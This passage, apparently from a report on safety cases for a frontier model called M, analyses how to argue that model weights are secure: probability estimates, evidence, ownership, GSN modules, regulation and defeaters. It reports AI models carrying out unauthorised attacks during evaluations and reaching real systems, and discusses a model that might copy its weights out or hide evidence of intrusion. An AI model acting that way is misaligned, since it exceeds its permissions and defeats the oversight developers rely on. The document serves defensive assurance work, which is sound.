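The developer also needs to give a probability and say how confident a reviewer should be in it. Suppose it claims that the attackers covered by SL3 have less than a 3% chance of obtaining M's weights. Reviewers are 90% confident in that figure, but think the chance is about 30% if it is wrong. Their overall estimate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 30%, or 5.7%. Under the 8.2% limit, that leaves about 2.5 percentage points for theft by states. If the reviewers were only 80% confident, their estimate would rise to 8.4%, which exceeds the limit even before theft by states is included.

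The full claim would then be: "There is a less than 3% chance that criminals, terrorists, corporate spies or insiders will obtain a usable copy of any version of M's weights between the end of training and the time this case lapses."

### The parts of the claim and their evidence

The developer could keep the earlier sub-claims that outsiders, lone employees and suppliers cannot take the weights. It should add a fourth sub-claim that if an attack gets through, staff will notice and stop it before a usable copy leaves.

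The developer also needs a side-claim that these four parts cover every route to the weights. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights is a useful check. It ranges from attacks on out-of-date software to bribery, wiretaps and an armed break-in, and the developer can assign each of them to one of the parts. RAND expects that attackers know of others. Bandur and colleagues suggest supporting such a claim with a search by an independent team. This search can find omissions but cannot prove that none remain.

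| Part | Possible evidence | What the evidence cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An inventory of copies, audits of controls, intrusion tests | That the inventory is complete, or that a more capable attacker would also fail |
| Insiders | Vetting, records of approvals, exercises in which a trusted employee tries to copy the weights | What people will do under bribery or threats, or whether two of them will work together |
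| Suppliers | Security reviews of vendors, a list of all software in use, checks on delivered equipment | That a part has no hidden flaw, including one the supplier does not know about |
| Detection and response | Timed exercises, records of past alarms | That staff would notice a method nobody has rehearsed |

An audit can show that a control worked in the cases the auditor examined, but not that the controls together are enough or that they will still work next month.

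Intrusion tests bear more directly on the claim, but they are weak evidence that the probability of theft is low. Suppose ten independent teams try to steal M's weights and all fail. If each team had a 26% chance of success, all ten would fail about one time in 20. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the tests rule out only success rates above 26%. To rule out rates above 3%, the developer would need 99 failures in a row, from teams as capable as the real attackers.

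The 3% in the claim also covers every attempt during the period, whereas a test covers one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 7.8% over four attempts and 33% over 20. RAND's feasibility ratings for each kind of attack have the same limitation, because they estimate the success of a single operation. Intrusion tests are mainly useful for finding weaknesses to fix.

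Protection against insiders needs separate evidence, because a company can have good defences against outsiders and few against its own staff. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, though the experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that they were a significant source of risk. A rule that two people must approve access stops a dishonest engineer working alone, but two can cooperate to get around it.

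For suppliers, the 2017 paper by Bloomfield and colleagues suggests buying devices anonymously or at random, so that the maker does not know which plant will receive them. A frontier developer could do this for network equipment but hardly for a large order of AI chips. The paper also suggests assessing the actual devices that arrive instead of a typical example. This would suit M better but cost more.

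Whether staff can detect a theft in time depends on how fast the thief can copy the weights. If the limit is ten megabytes a second, as in the earlier example, and staff need 24 hours to notice and cut the connection, the thief leaves with 43% of the file. At 100 megabytes a second, the thief has the whole file in under six hours, long before staff respond. A timed exercise of the staff's response is therefore useful evidence only alongside a test of the limit on outgoing data. A lack of alarms is weak evidence of security, since RAND notes that the most persistent attackers often go undiscovered for years.

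The security measures can also interfere with the safeguards. Two-person approval protects the weights, but it could delay an engineer who has to repair a broken filter at night. Bandur and colleagues warn that just adding security claims next to safety claims creates silos, where people are less likely to notice such conflicts. They prefer to rewrite the claims together. M's developer could write one claim about emergency changes that covers both how quickly staff can repair a filter and who watches them do it.

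### Checklists and false confidence

A developer might respond to all this by treating the security claim as a checklist. RAND's levels make this easy, because "M is protected at SL3" sounds like a conclusion. But RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and warns that a very prescriptive framework can draw attention away from what an organisation needs. The 2013 paper by Bloomfield and colleagues carries a similar risk, since it matches one claim, that staff have configured the device properly, to ten controls from an American government catalogue. A developer could start from such a list, but would still have to explain why those ten controls would stop the attackers in question.

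Mohamad's findings from other industries give reasons to take this objection seriously. Companies in safety-critical fields mostly left security evidence to individual teams, with no framework for the whole organisation, and their difficulties were more organisational than technical. The published methods he reviewed had no way to check the quality of the resulting security cases. The CASCADE method includes such checks, and security experts at a large vehicle manufacturer judged that it would suit the company's development process. Their opinion is evidence that a company could use CASCADE, but it doesn't show that doing so would make the company's cars harder to attack.

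Assessors of AI companies have even fewer tools. *AI Security Priorities* lists protocols for auditing these companies and specifications for the most demanding intrusion tests among the things the field still has to develop. Three of its contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells such services, and they disclose that it could profit from the recommendations. But developers' public reports also suggest that the tools are missing, since they list many controls and give few test results.

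A poor argument for weight security could be worse than an honest assumption. Suppose the real probability that someone steals M's weights is 15%, and a board's limit is 8.2%. If the safety case simply assumes the weights are secure, the board guesses 20% and rejects the deployment. After reading a polished but weak security argument, the same board lowers its estimate to 5% and approves the deployment, even though the real risk is above its limit.

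This could happen, and there is too little research on safety cases to tell how often it would. It is a good reason to have someone try to break the argument before the board reads it and to mark unsupported parts as undeveloped, but a weaker reason to go back to an assumption. A different board might take the bare assumption as reassurance and guess 2%, and a sceptical specialist would then have no figures or test results to correct.

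### How security evidence ages

Bloomfield and colleagues (2017) point out that security controls weaken as attackers improve, even if nobody changes the controls. Their example is cryptographic hash functions, which computers use to check that nobody has altered a file. Researchers gradually find ways to break these functions, while industrial equipment that relies on them may stay in service for decades. Evidence about M's security may go out of date in months, because attackers can now use AI.

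The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. AISI then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into this network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

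*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps took five months to design, build and secure the network, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs.

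The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore weakens evidence that attackers cannot get in more than it weakens evidence that staff would catch them. The public cannot use these models without safeguards, but someone who had stolen the weights of a similar model could run it without them.

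Suppose that before these models existed, M's developer hired a team to steal the weights, and the team's failure persuaded reviewers that a single attempt had a 0.1% chance of success. A criminal group that had to pay skilled people might make five attempts, for a combined chance of about 0.5%. At $168 each, 31 attempts would cost about $5,200 and, if they were independent, would raise the combined chance above the 3% in M's claim. The $168 figure comes from a different network, and a real security team would probably be more alert after a few failures. Still, the conclusion drawn from the original test would be wrong, even though the test would be as accurate as before.

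RAND's categories of attacker are also out of date. RAND defines each category by resources and capabilities, and offers names such as "cybercrime syndicates" only as examples. In 2024, it associated large supplies of zero-days, software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about, with the state attackers that SL4 addresses. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold if it can find such flaws in many hardened real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. According to Constantin, AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. A criminal group with such a model may belong in a higher category than it did in 2024, and SL3 measures might no longer stop it.

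Tests of models also go out of date quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. By December, AISI had reported that the same model could break into Zero Energy every time. The two organisations used different targets, so both findings may be correct, but a developer that had relied on the first would have had to revisit its argument within three months.

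Some security evidence ages more slowly. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported in November that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Evidence that M's developer installs software updates promptly and controls its passwords is therefore still valuable, but evidence that nobody could find a new way in must be renewed more often. The developer should record what tools the attackers had in each test, and repeat the test when a much more capable model appears, even if the planned review is months away.

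M's developer could also turn off M's safeguards and use it to attack a replica of the developer's network. That would show what a thief with a similar model could do. But the test would be reassuring only if M had performed at its full ability, and the developer would need some reason to believe that it had.

### When security depends on the model's good behaviour

The developer might use M to write code for the servers that hold its weights, or to review access logs for signs of theft. The developer might then argue that the weights are secure partly because M is well behaved and would not copy itself elsewhere or hide evidence of an intrusion. In another part of the safety case, it might argue that M is well behaved because it passed its tests, and that the results still apply because nobody has been able to alter the weights or the test records. This reasoning is circular, because each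 argument relies on the other's conclusion.

Let *B* be the statement that M behaves as intended, and *W* the statement that its weights are secure. The developer has shown that *W* is true if *B* is, and that *B* is true if *W* is. Both conditionals also hold if M is misbehaving and its weights are not secure, so they give a reviewer no reason to believe either *B* or *W*.

Recent tests suggest that developers should not simply take *B* for granted. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes simulated tasks in which the model was supposed only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. It carried out unauthorised attacks, more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had turned off the filters that would normally block such actions, and nothing real was at risk. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin,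 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials.

The most direct way to break the circle is to argue for *W* without using *B*. The developer would assume that M is hostile and show that M still could not get the weights out, even with all its skills and permissions. The evidence might include hardware limits on outgoing data, and exercises in which the developer instructs M to try to get the weights out. The developer could then use *W* in its argument about M's behaviour. This standard is hard to meet for a model that can break into hardened networks, and *AI Security Priorities* still lists threat models for AI systems that attack their own hosts as work to be done.

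The developer could also arrange the two arguments chronologically. Records from before M had any access to the company's systems could show that nobody had tampered with the weights by the time testers examined them. The test results could then justify giving M a small, closely watched job, and its record in that job could justify a larger one. Each step relies only on earlier ones, so the argument is not circular. But it needs a starting point that does not depend on M, and a mistake at any stage affects everything after it.

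The 2013 paper by Bloomfield and colleagues warned that the software tools used to build and check a device might insert malicious code or deliberately fail to report what they found. An AI model that writes security code or reviews logs is a tool of this kind. M's developer should therefore keep some evidence that does not pass through M, such as logs on machines M cannot alter and a sample of code that people have checked without M's help.

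A safety case that assumes weight security without arguing for it may count the same protection twice. Suppose the developer has two barriers against theft, each with a 1% chance of failing. If they are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If both depend on M behaving well, and there is a 0.5% chance that it does not, the chance that both fail is at least one in 200, which is 50 times higher.

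## Who owns the weight security claim

M's safety team can write a claim about weight security, but it does not run the servers that hold the weights, and the people who do may never read the safety case. The developer might try to close this gap by naming an owner for the claim. However, "owner" could mean someone with any of three jobs:

- **Producing the evidence:** testing the controls, vetting staff, counting the copies and recording the results.
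- **Keeping the claim true:** watching for changes that weaken security, correcting them, and reporting when the evidence no longer supports the claim.
- **Answering for the safety conclusion:** deciding that M is safe enough to deploy, given everything the case relies on, and being accountable if it is not.

Strictly speaking, only the person with the second job owns the claim, and that job is the easiest to leave unfilled. Suppose an outside firm tries to steal M's weights in January and fails. In March, the developer copies M to a new data centre that the firm never tested. In April, an executive renews M's approval after reading the January report. The firm did its work properly and the executive looked at real evidence, but nobody had the job of noticing that the March copy left the claim without support.

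### Dividing the work on Model M

Suppose the developer has a safety team and a security team, rents some of its servers from a cloud host, and leaves the approval of deployments to an executive, who works within a risk limit set by the board. The jobs could be divided like this:

| Party | Evidence it produces | What it keeps true | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Tests of the safeguards, and an estimate of the harm a stolen copy could do | The claim that the safeguards hold | The quality of the safety case |
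| Security team | An inventory of copies, intrusion tests and access records | The security premise as a whole | Prompt warning when the premise loses support |
| Cloud host | Audits of its buildings, staff and hardware | Sub-claims about its own sites | What it promised the developer by contract |
| Executive | None | The budget and authority that the other three need | The conclusion that M is safe enough |

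The head of security is the natural owner of the weight security claim, provided the job comes with enough authority to keep the claim true. Someone who cannot delay a move to a new data centre or take away a senior researcher's access can only report that the claim has become false.

The security team should not decide how much security is enough, because that depends on how much harm a stolen copy could do. The safety team is better placed to judge that harm, but not to judge whether the security works. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, argue that a specialist in one field, working alone, is unlikely to have the oversight and authority to judge effects in the other. They warn that safety engineers who know little about security may become overconfident in their own argument. A practical division is for the safety team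 to set the limit, such as the 8.2% probability of theft in the earlier example, and for the security team to show whether it can meet that limit.

The cloud host can own sub-claims about its buildings and staff, but not the whole weight security claim, because it doesn't control copies of the weights held elsewhere. The developer remains responsible for checking the host's work. *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide from the British standards body BSI, treats it as a warning sign when the owners of a system assume that their suppliers are managing the risks. It advises whoever owns the risk to keep assessing it together with those suppliers. The contract should therefore require the host to report changes and break-ins, as well as to hold a security certificate when it signs.

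An owner who produces most of the evidence is also assessing their own work. A head of security may hesitate to report that the premise has failed, particularly if the report would stop a profitable service. One remedy is a reviewer who does not work for the head of security. Vankeirsbilck's *Co-assuring Security and Safety during software Development* lists 15 shared principles for safety and security from a code of practice by the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body. One is that the independence of a review should be proportionate to the potential harm. The first principle places accountability for both safety and security at board level.

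Board accountability matters because executives can be part of the threat. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the argument for the highest capability threshold should cover insiders up to and including the chief executive. If the executive who approves M could also copy its weights, the evidence about that executive's access should go to the board.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggested in 2013 that people writing a safety case could map claims and evidence to the organisations responsible for them, and draw the boundaries between organisations on the case's diagram. They mention this in a table and do not test it, but it is easy to try. On M's diagram, one line would enclose everything the developer supports and another would enclose everything the host supports. Every arrow that crosses a line needs a supporting agreement, and any box outside both lines has no owner. A repair company that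 replaces the host's failed disks might appear in such a box. The Fireworks break-in through an outside cloud provider shows why somebody should look for these boxes before an attack happens.

### A security case that the safety case cites

M's safety case can cite a separate security case for the premise, as described earlier. But if the security case supports a weaker claim than the safety case needs, the developer is still assuming the difference. GSN has an extension for arguments in several parts, which it calls modules, and some of its symbols help to expose this problem. SCSC defines four that M's developer could use:

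- **Away goal:** a rectangle with a line across its lower half, which repeats a goal from another module word for word and names that module. The author cannot add support beneath it, because the support belongs in the other module.
- **"To be supported by contract" marker:** a small symbol beneath a goal. It means that support should come from another module, through a contract that the author has yet to identify.
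- **Module interface:** a list of what a module makes public, including the goals that others may cite, the goals that still need outside support, and the context and assumptions that apply to them.
- **Contract module:** a short argument that shows how goals in some modules support a goal in another, and why the contexts of those goals are consistent.

An away goal is the simplest choice if the security team has already published the exact claim the safety team needs. An author can also attach an away goal to another goal with the hollow-headed arrow that means "in the context of". SCSC suggests this where a goal needs more justification than fits in a justification symbol. M's developer could therefore make weight security a condition of the whole argument and also support it with evidence, which the core symbols do not allow.

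The marker suits an earlier stage, when the safety team knows what it needs but the security team has not finished its case. It shows readers where the support should come from, which a plain undeveloped goal does not. It could also stay in place for years. SCSC lets an author leave it if a higher-level diagram of the modules shows where the support is. A reader who finds no contract on that diagram should treat weight security as an assumption, whatever the author intended.

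The security team can protect its secrets by publishing the top claim and its context in the interface while keeping the network plans and test reports inside the module. But a shortened interface should still include all the context that applies to each of its goals, even context attached much higher in the argument. The team could therefore hide how its controls work, but it should disclose which attackers its claim doesn't cover.

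A contract module takes more work and is most useful when the claim the safety team needs does not exactly match the claims other modules support. If M's weights are on both the developer's servers and a host's, the contract can combine a goal from the security team with one from the host. When the developer changes hosts, it replaces the host's module and the contract, but the safety team's module can stay unchanged if the new host supports an equivalent claim.

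The modules can support each other as long as the combined argument has no loops. Each team sees mainly its own half, so a loop between modules is harder to notice than one within a single diagram. Whoever writes the contract should trace the argument through both modules and look in particular for the loop described earlier between M's good behaviour and the security of its weights.

### The same words with different attackers

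Suppose the safety team's goal is "M's weights are secure while this case is in force". The security case has a goal with the same wording, so the safety team cites it as an away goal. But a context element in the security case defines "secure" as protected against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and insiders, and excludes leading states. The safety case has no such exclusion, since its top claim covers misuse of any copy of M, whoever took it.

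An author who cites an away goal asserts that its context is consistent with the context and assumptions of the goal it supports. In this example, that assertion is false. In a similar example from SCSC, one module needs a property to hold seven days a week, but another offers it only from Monday to Friday. The contract between them is invalid, even if the evidence for Monday to Friday is excellent.

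SCSC's guidance sets out four checks for any link between modules, whether the author uses an away goal, a table or a contract module. For M, they would go like this:

| Check | Result for M |
|---|---|
| Do the supporting goals match the goal that needs support? | Only in part, because the matching words cover different attackers |
| Are their contexts consistent? | No, because the security case excludes states and the safety case does not |
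| Do the cited elements exist in the other module? | Yes |
| Is the support sufficient? | No, because it leaves out theft by states |

M's link passes only the third check, the one SCSC expects software to enforce. A drawing tool could therefore report that every reference works while the argument has a large gap. A person who understands both documents has to make the other three checks.

The earlier figures show how much risk this gap could add. The risk of a catastrophe was 0.1% if the weights stayed secure and 5% after a theft, and the board would accept 0.5%. Suppose the security case shows that the attackers it covers have at most a 3% chance of stealing the weights. If a board member takes this as the total probability of theft, the overall risk is 0.1% + 3% × 4.9%, or about 0.25%, half the limit. Now suppose that states, which the case doesn't cover, have an independent 10% chance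 of success. The total chance of theft is then 1 − 0.97 × 0.90, or 12.7%, and the overall risk is about 0.72%. The board would have approved a deployment well above its limit, even though the security team's figure was correct.

The limit would hold only if the probability of theft by a state were below about 5.3%. The developer could write a contract module that supports the safety team's goal with the security team's goal about ordinary attackers and a new goal about states. If the developer has no evidence for the new goal, the contract can cite a declared assumption instead. SCSC has a symbol for an assumption from another module, the away assumption, and expects authors to use it mainly in contracts.

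That assumption also needs an owner, which should be the executive. The security team has already said it cannot support the claim against state attackers, and the safety team has no means of supporting it either. The executive can accept the assumption, reject it or restrict the deployment. But if neither case mentions state attackers again after the security team excludes them, the executive accepts the risk without knowing it.

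The security case and the safety case may not match in the period or systems they cover, as well as in the attackers. The security case might cover the weights only from launch day, while the safety case depends on protection from the end of training. The security case might also include the servers that answer customers but omit the copies on research machines. SCSC says that recording context properly is perhaps the most critical part of using modules well, but is extremely difficult for complex systems. Checklists help with familiar errors, such as different units of measurement, but can miss subtler ones.

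A link that passes all four checks can still fail later if the claim it points to changes. SCSC advises authors to consider renaming a public goal when its scope or context changes, to avoid confusion with the old one. Anthropic kept the name "ASL-3" when it narrowed that security standard in May 2025, so a safety case that cited the standard by name would have looked unchanged.

The two cases also change at different speeds. Netkachova, Müller and colleagues (2015), in *Investigation into a Layered Approach to Architecting Security-Informed Safety Cases*, note that aircraft makers seldom change their designs, for the sake of safety certification, while the security parts need frequent updates. If M's safety case cites version 12 of the security case, that citation is soon out of date. If each document must cite the latest version of the other, revising one forces a revision of the other.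 SCSC suggests a separate index that records which versions belong together. M's security team could then update its case every week, and the index would show which version the executive approved.

### Keeping two teams in step

In March 2025, an SCSC working group published *Security Informed Safety*, guidance on how to build a joint argument about safety and security. The group had found plenty of general principles and industry standards but little advice on how to structure such an argument. According to SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* web page, the guidance covers how to align safety and security work over the life of a project so that each informs the other. It builds on the principles in the IET code and uses the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF), which Johnson and Kelly proposed in 2019.

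SSAF is a compromise between separate and combined safety and security work. Johnson and Kelly reject fully separate work because a safety argument that ignores security deserves little confidence, and because engineers then discover conflicts late, when changes cost more. They also reject a single combined process. By their account, nobody had persuaded industry to adopt one widely, partly because the two professions think differently. Safety engineers mostly value openness and assume the operator means well, while security engineers face intelligent opponents and treat hiding information as a legitimate defence. Security teams also tend to be smaller, so they cannot attend every meeting a combined process would require.

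Under SSAF, the safety and security teams work separately but must exchange specified information at fixed points. They also link their records, so when the security team changes its entry for a weakness, the safety team's entries for related hazards change too. The framework includes steps for restricting what the teams share, which matters because an attacker can use a transparent safety argument to find a system's weaknesses.

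To avoid the silos that Bandur and colleagues warned about, the safety and security teams at M's developer should also write a joint claim wherever a control affects both safety and security, as with emergency repairs to the filters. The safety team does not need to know how the security team vets engineers.

The evidence for SSAF is thin. Johnson later evaluated parts of it in case studies for a doctoral thesis and found that it had "some utility" in modelling how the two fields relate and in finding organisational gaps. Nobody appears to have published a trial at an AI developer. In the summer of 2025, the working group was still writing guidance on considering security when evaluating safety risk. It had also paused its work on matching the two professions' terms, so M's teams would have to define "secure" themselves.

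They could start by exchanging information at four fixed points: when the safety team sets the limit on theft, before the executive approves M, before anyone moves or copies the weights to a new place, and when attackers gain an important new ability. The last point follows advice from Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, who recommend in *Impact of security on safety* that a self-driving vehicle's hazard analysis be reviewed periodically, when a safety-related part changes, and when new information about threats or weaknesses arrives.

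According to BSI, safety and security teams that work without such exchanges cannot verify each other's assumptions, so they "tend to assume the best" and treat each other's measures as perfect. BSI advises each team to record all its assumptions and test the other's. It also warns against treating a safety sign-off as if it included a security sign-off. On M's approval form, the head of security should therefore sign for the premise separately, with the attackers, copies and dates written beside the signature.

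UK government guidance from November 2025, *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors*, recommends escalating requirements that fall outside a team's scope. Defending against state attackers is outside the scope of M's security team, so the team should escalate it instead of leaving it in a context box. Companies could do something similar with each other. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025) page lists a standard under which makers of health software and medical devices can use assurance cases to exchange information with care providers. M's developer could ask its cloud host for a short security case with a published interface, which would be easier to check against M's safety case than a certificate.

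The developer should also decide in advance who settles conflicts between the two teams. Netkachova and colleagues studied a gateway that controls the flow of data between more and less secure parts of an aircraft. Security may require the crew to cut some of those flows when the threat of attack is high, but safety may require messages that the security rules would normally block when the flight is difficult. The researchers suggest that the system may need a manual override for when both happen at once. M's staff could face a similar choice if the security team suspects a theft and wants to disconnect the network immediately. Disconnecting it could cut off the logs that staff use to catch abusers while M keeps answering requests, so somebody with the authority to shut M down completely has to be on duty.

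### Whom the law makes responsible

The rules in Europe and California both require AI developers to protect weights, but they differ in how closely they connect this duty to the safety assessment.

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (broadly, one capable enough to cause large-scale harm) to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more detail, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to enough protection to keep the risks from theft and unauthorised access acceptable, which makes security part of the judgement about risk. They must also set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders.

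For each model, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and describes foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Theft of the weights would be an obvious condition for M. The Code does not require a safety case in GSN or CAE, but a developer that assumed its weights were secure would have trouble writing this report.

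The Code also requires signatories to define responsibilities close to the three jobs described earlier: who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the work is adequate. But these responsibilities cover systemic risk as a whole. A company could name an owner for the risk of biological misuse and still have nobody responsible for reporting that the security premise behind its assessment of that risk has failed.

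California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, how it reviews mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model, and how it secures unreleased model weights against modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry this out. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties if a developer breaks its framework.

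Risk assessment and weight security are separate items in the Californian list, so a developer could describe them in separate chapters and never state that the first depends on the second. SB 53 therefore makes the developer responsible for having security practices and following them, but leaves it to the developer to connect them to its safety conclusion. A company does not take on the European or the Californian duty merely by renting servers to the developer. The developer needs a contract that lets it find out whether M's host is careless and act if so.

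The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. At the signing of the White House accord on "super intelligence" in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until December, when the six signatories agreed on some with the government. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

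- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of these five commitments mentions weight security by name. A company could include it among its technical safety controls, or define those controls as filters and refusal training and leave the weights to its existing security department. The commitments do create roles that could cover the three jobs. The internal team could track the premise, the auditor could check the evidence, and the board committee could ask who is responsible for the conclusion. But the pledges are voluntary, and Stan reports that the auditors have no fixed deadline.

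The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent servers to AI developers, did not sign. A signatory that stores weights with either company would have to use a contract to hold that company to its new standards.

A separate federal review of models before release may make another party responsible for weight security. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that submitted models would stay in high-security environments for 30 days, with detailed access logs and limits on employee access. The government has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell who would be responsible for security during those 30 days. If M went through this review, its security team should find out who that is before submitting the model, and should inventory any copy held for the review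 under a named owner.

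## What a security failure does to the claims that depend on it

Suppose M's head of security reports that someone outside the developer's control has the weights. The security premise is now false, and the effect on the rest of the safety case depends on whether the developer assumed the premise or argued for it.

As before, let *S* be the statement that M's safeguards hold, *W* the security premise, and *R* the top claim that the risk of serious misuse is below T. If the developer assumed *W* and has good evidence for *S*, the case established "if *W*, then *R*". That conditional is still true after the theft, but it can no longer be used to support *R*, because *W* is false. If the developer instead argued for *W* as a sub-claim, *R* loses one of the supports it needs.

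Neither result shows that *R* is false. The risk from M may still be below T if, for example, the thief is a state that locks its copy away. To know whether *R* still holds, the board needs an estimate of the risk after a theft. In the earlier example, that estimate was 5% and the limit was 0.5%, so *R* would be false. A developer who never made that estimate could only tell the board that the argument no longer supported *R*.

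A developer can notice a problem earlier if the safety case argues that the weights are secure instead of assuming it. An audit might find, for example, that a control the argument relies on has been switched off, and the developer may then still have time to prevent a theft. A bare assumption has no supporting evidence that could weaken, so the developer may notice a problem only when somebody discovers a theft.

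The wording of the premise matters too. In its fuller version, M's developer claimed that the attackers covered had less than a 3% chance of obtaining the weights. One theft does not contradict that, because events with a 3% chance sometimes happen, but it should shake a reviewer's confidence. In the earlier example, reviewers were 90% confident in the 3% figure and put the chance at 30% if it was wrong. After a theft by one of those attackers, their confidence should fall to

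(0.9 × 3%) ÷ (0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 30%) = 47%.

After one model is stolen, reviewers should raise their estimate of the chance of losing another of the developer's models protected by the same controls from 5.7% to about 17%. A theft therefore affects every safety case that relies on the same security case, including those for models that were not stolen.

### How a doubt spreads upwards

SCSC added a dialectic extension to GSN in Version 3 so that people can record challenges to an argument in its diagram. A reviewer of M's case might add a goal stating that the limit on outgoing data was off from March to May, support it with a system log, and link it as a challenge to the goal that relies on the limit. If the challenge succeeds, the author marks the challenged goal as defeated. A later reader can then see what failed, which would be hard to reconstruct if the author had corrected the diagram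 without recording the change.

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby call such doubts defeaters and distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that contradicts a claim, such as a copy of M on a criminal's server. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence for a claim is inadequate, though the claim may still be true. In their example, an engineer uses the previous version of a system to check a method for judging test results, but the requirements have since changed. The disabled limit on outgoing data is an undercutting defeater for M's security premise, because it does not show that anyone took the weights.

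Bloomfield and Rushby require the author to deal with every defeater anyone identifies. The author can show that the doubt is mistaken, or change the system or the case so that it no longer matters. Some doubt always remains, and they accept this if the people responsible have examined it and made a conscious decision about it.

Until somebody resolves a defeater, every claim above it is unsupported. For M, the disabled limit undermines the claim that staff would stop a theft in time. That claim supports *W*, which supports *R*, so a single fault in one data centre can leave the top claim unsupported even while every filter works perfectly. The rule governs only what a board may rely on, not how likely a claim is to be true. A board should not rely on a conclusion when it knows that part of the argument is missing.

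In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues and tried to quantify confidence in it. That part had only seven components, but to reach 95% confidence in its main claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each one, whether they multiplied the probabilities or added up the doubts. They think developers would find this very hard to achieve, but they caution that the result applies to independent claims that must all be true.

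By the same arithmetic, if a defeater lowers confidence in one of the seven components from 99.3% to 80%, confidence in the main claim drops from 95% to about 76%. This figure cannot replace the rule, since 76% confidence does not justify leaving a known fault unaddressed, but it can help staff decide what to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by their effect on confidence and on the argument's logic, how likely they are to prove justified, and how much work they would take to resolve.

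### Theft, loss of evidence and near misses

Three kinds of event could make M's developer reconsider the security premise:

- **Theft:** someone outside the developer's control obtains the weights.
- **Loss of evidence:** the developer finds that its evidence for the premise is wrong, missing or out of date, but nobody has shown that a theft took place.
- **Near miss:** an attacker gets into the company, or a member of staff betrays it, but apparently without reaching the weights.

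A theft defeats *W* and weakens the evidence for *S*, because the thief can practise on the copy. Losing evidence is harder to handle, because it raises separate doubts about the past and the future. If the limit on outgoing data was off for three months, switching it back on protects the weights from that day on, but it does not show that nobody copied them during the gap. This matters because M's premise covers the whole period since the end of training.

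Suppose reviewers think the probability of theft was 12% a year while the limit was off. Three months at that rate add about three percentage points, more than a third of the 8.2% the board could tolerate. Only evidence about those months can reduce that figure. Traffic records from a separate system might show that nobody transferred several terabytes. If the same fault also stopped the records, as happened with Anthropic's filters for outside contractors, the developer may never find out whether the weights were stolen.

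Two incidents from October 2026 show that the usual reactions to a near miss can be too simple. The company tends to point out that the weights are safe, and its critics reply that its security has failed.

### The Cathedral intrusion at Anthropic

Cathedral, a security startup only a few months old, disclosed on 26 October that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The agents got in through third-party software for tasks such as sales, human resources and IT, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that they had entered a limited set of systems, but said they never reached customer conversations, source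 code or model weights.

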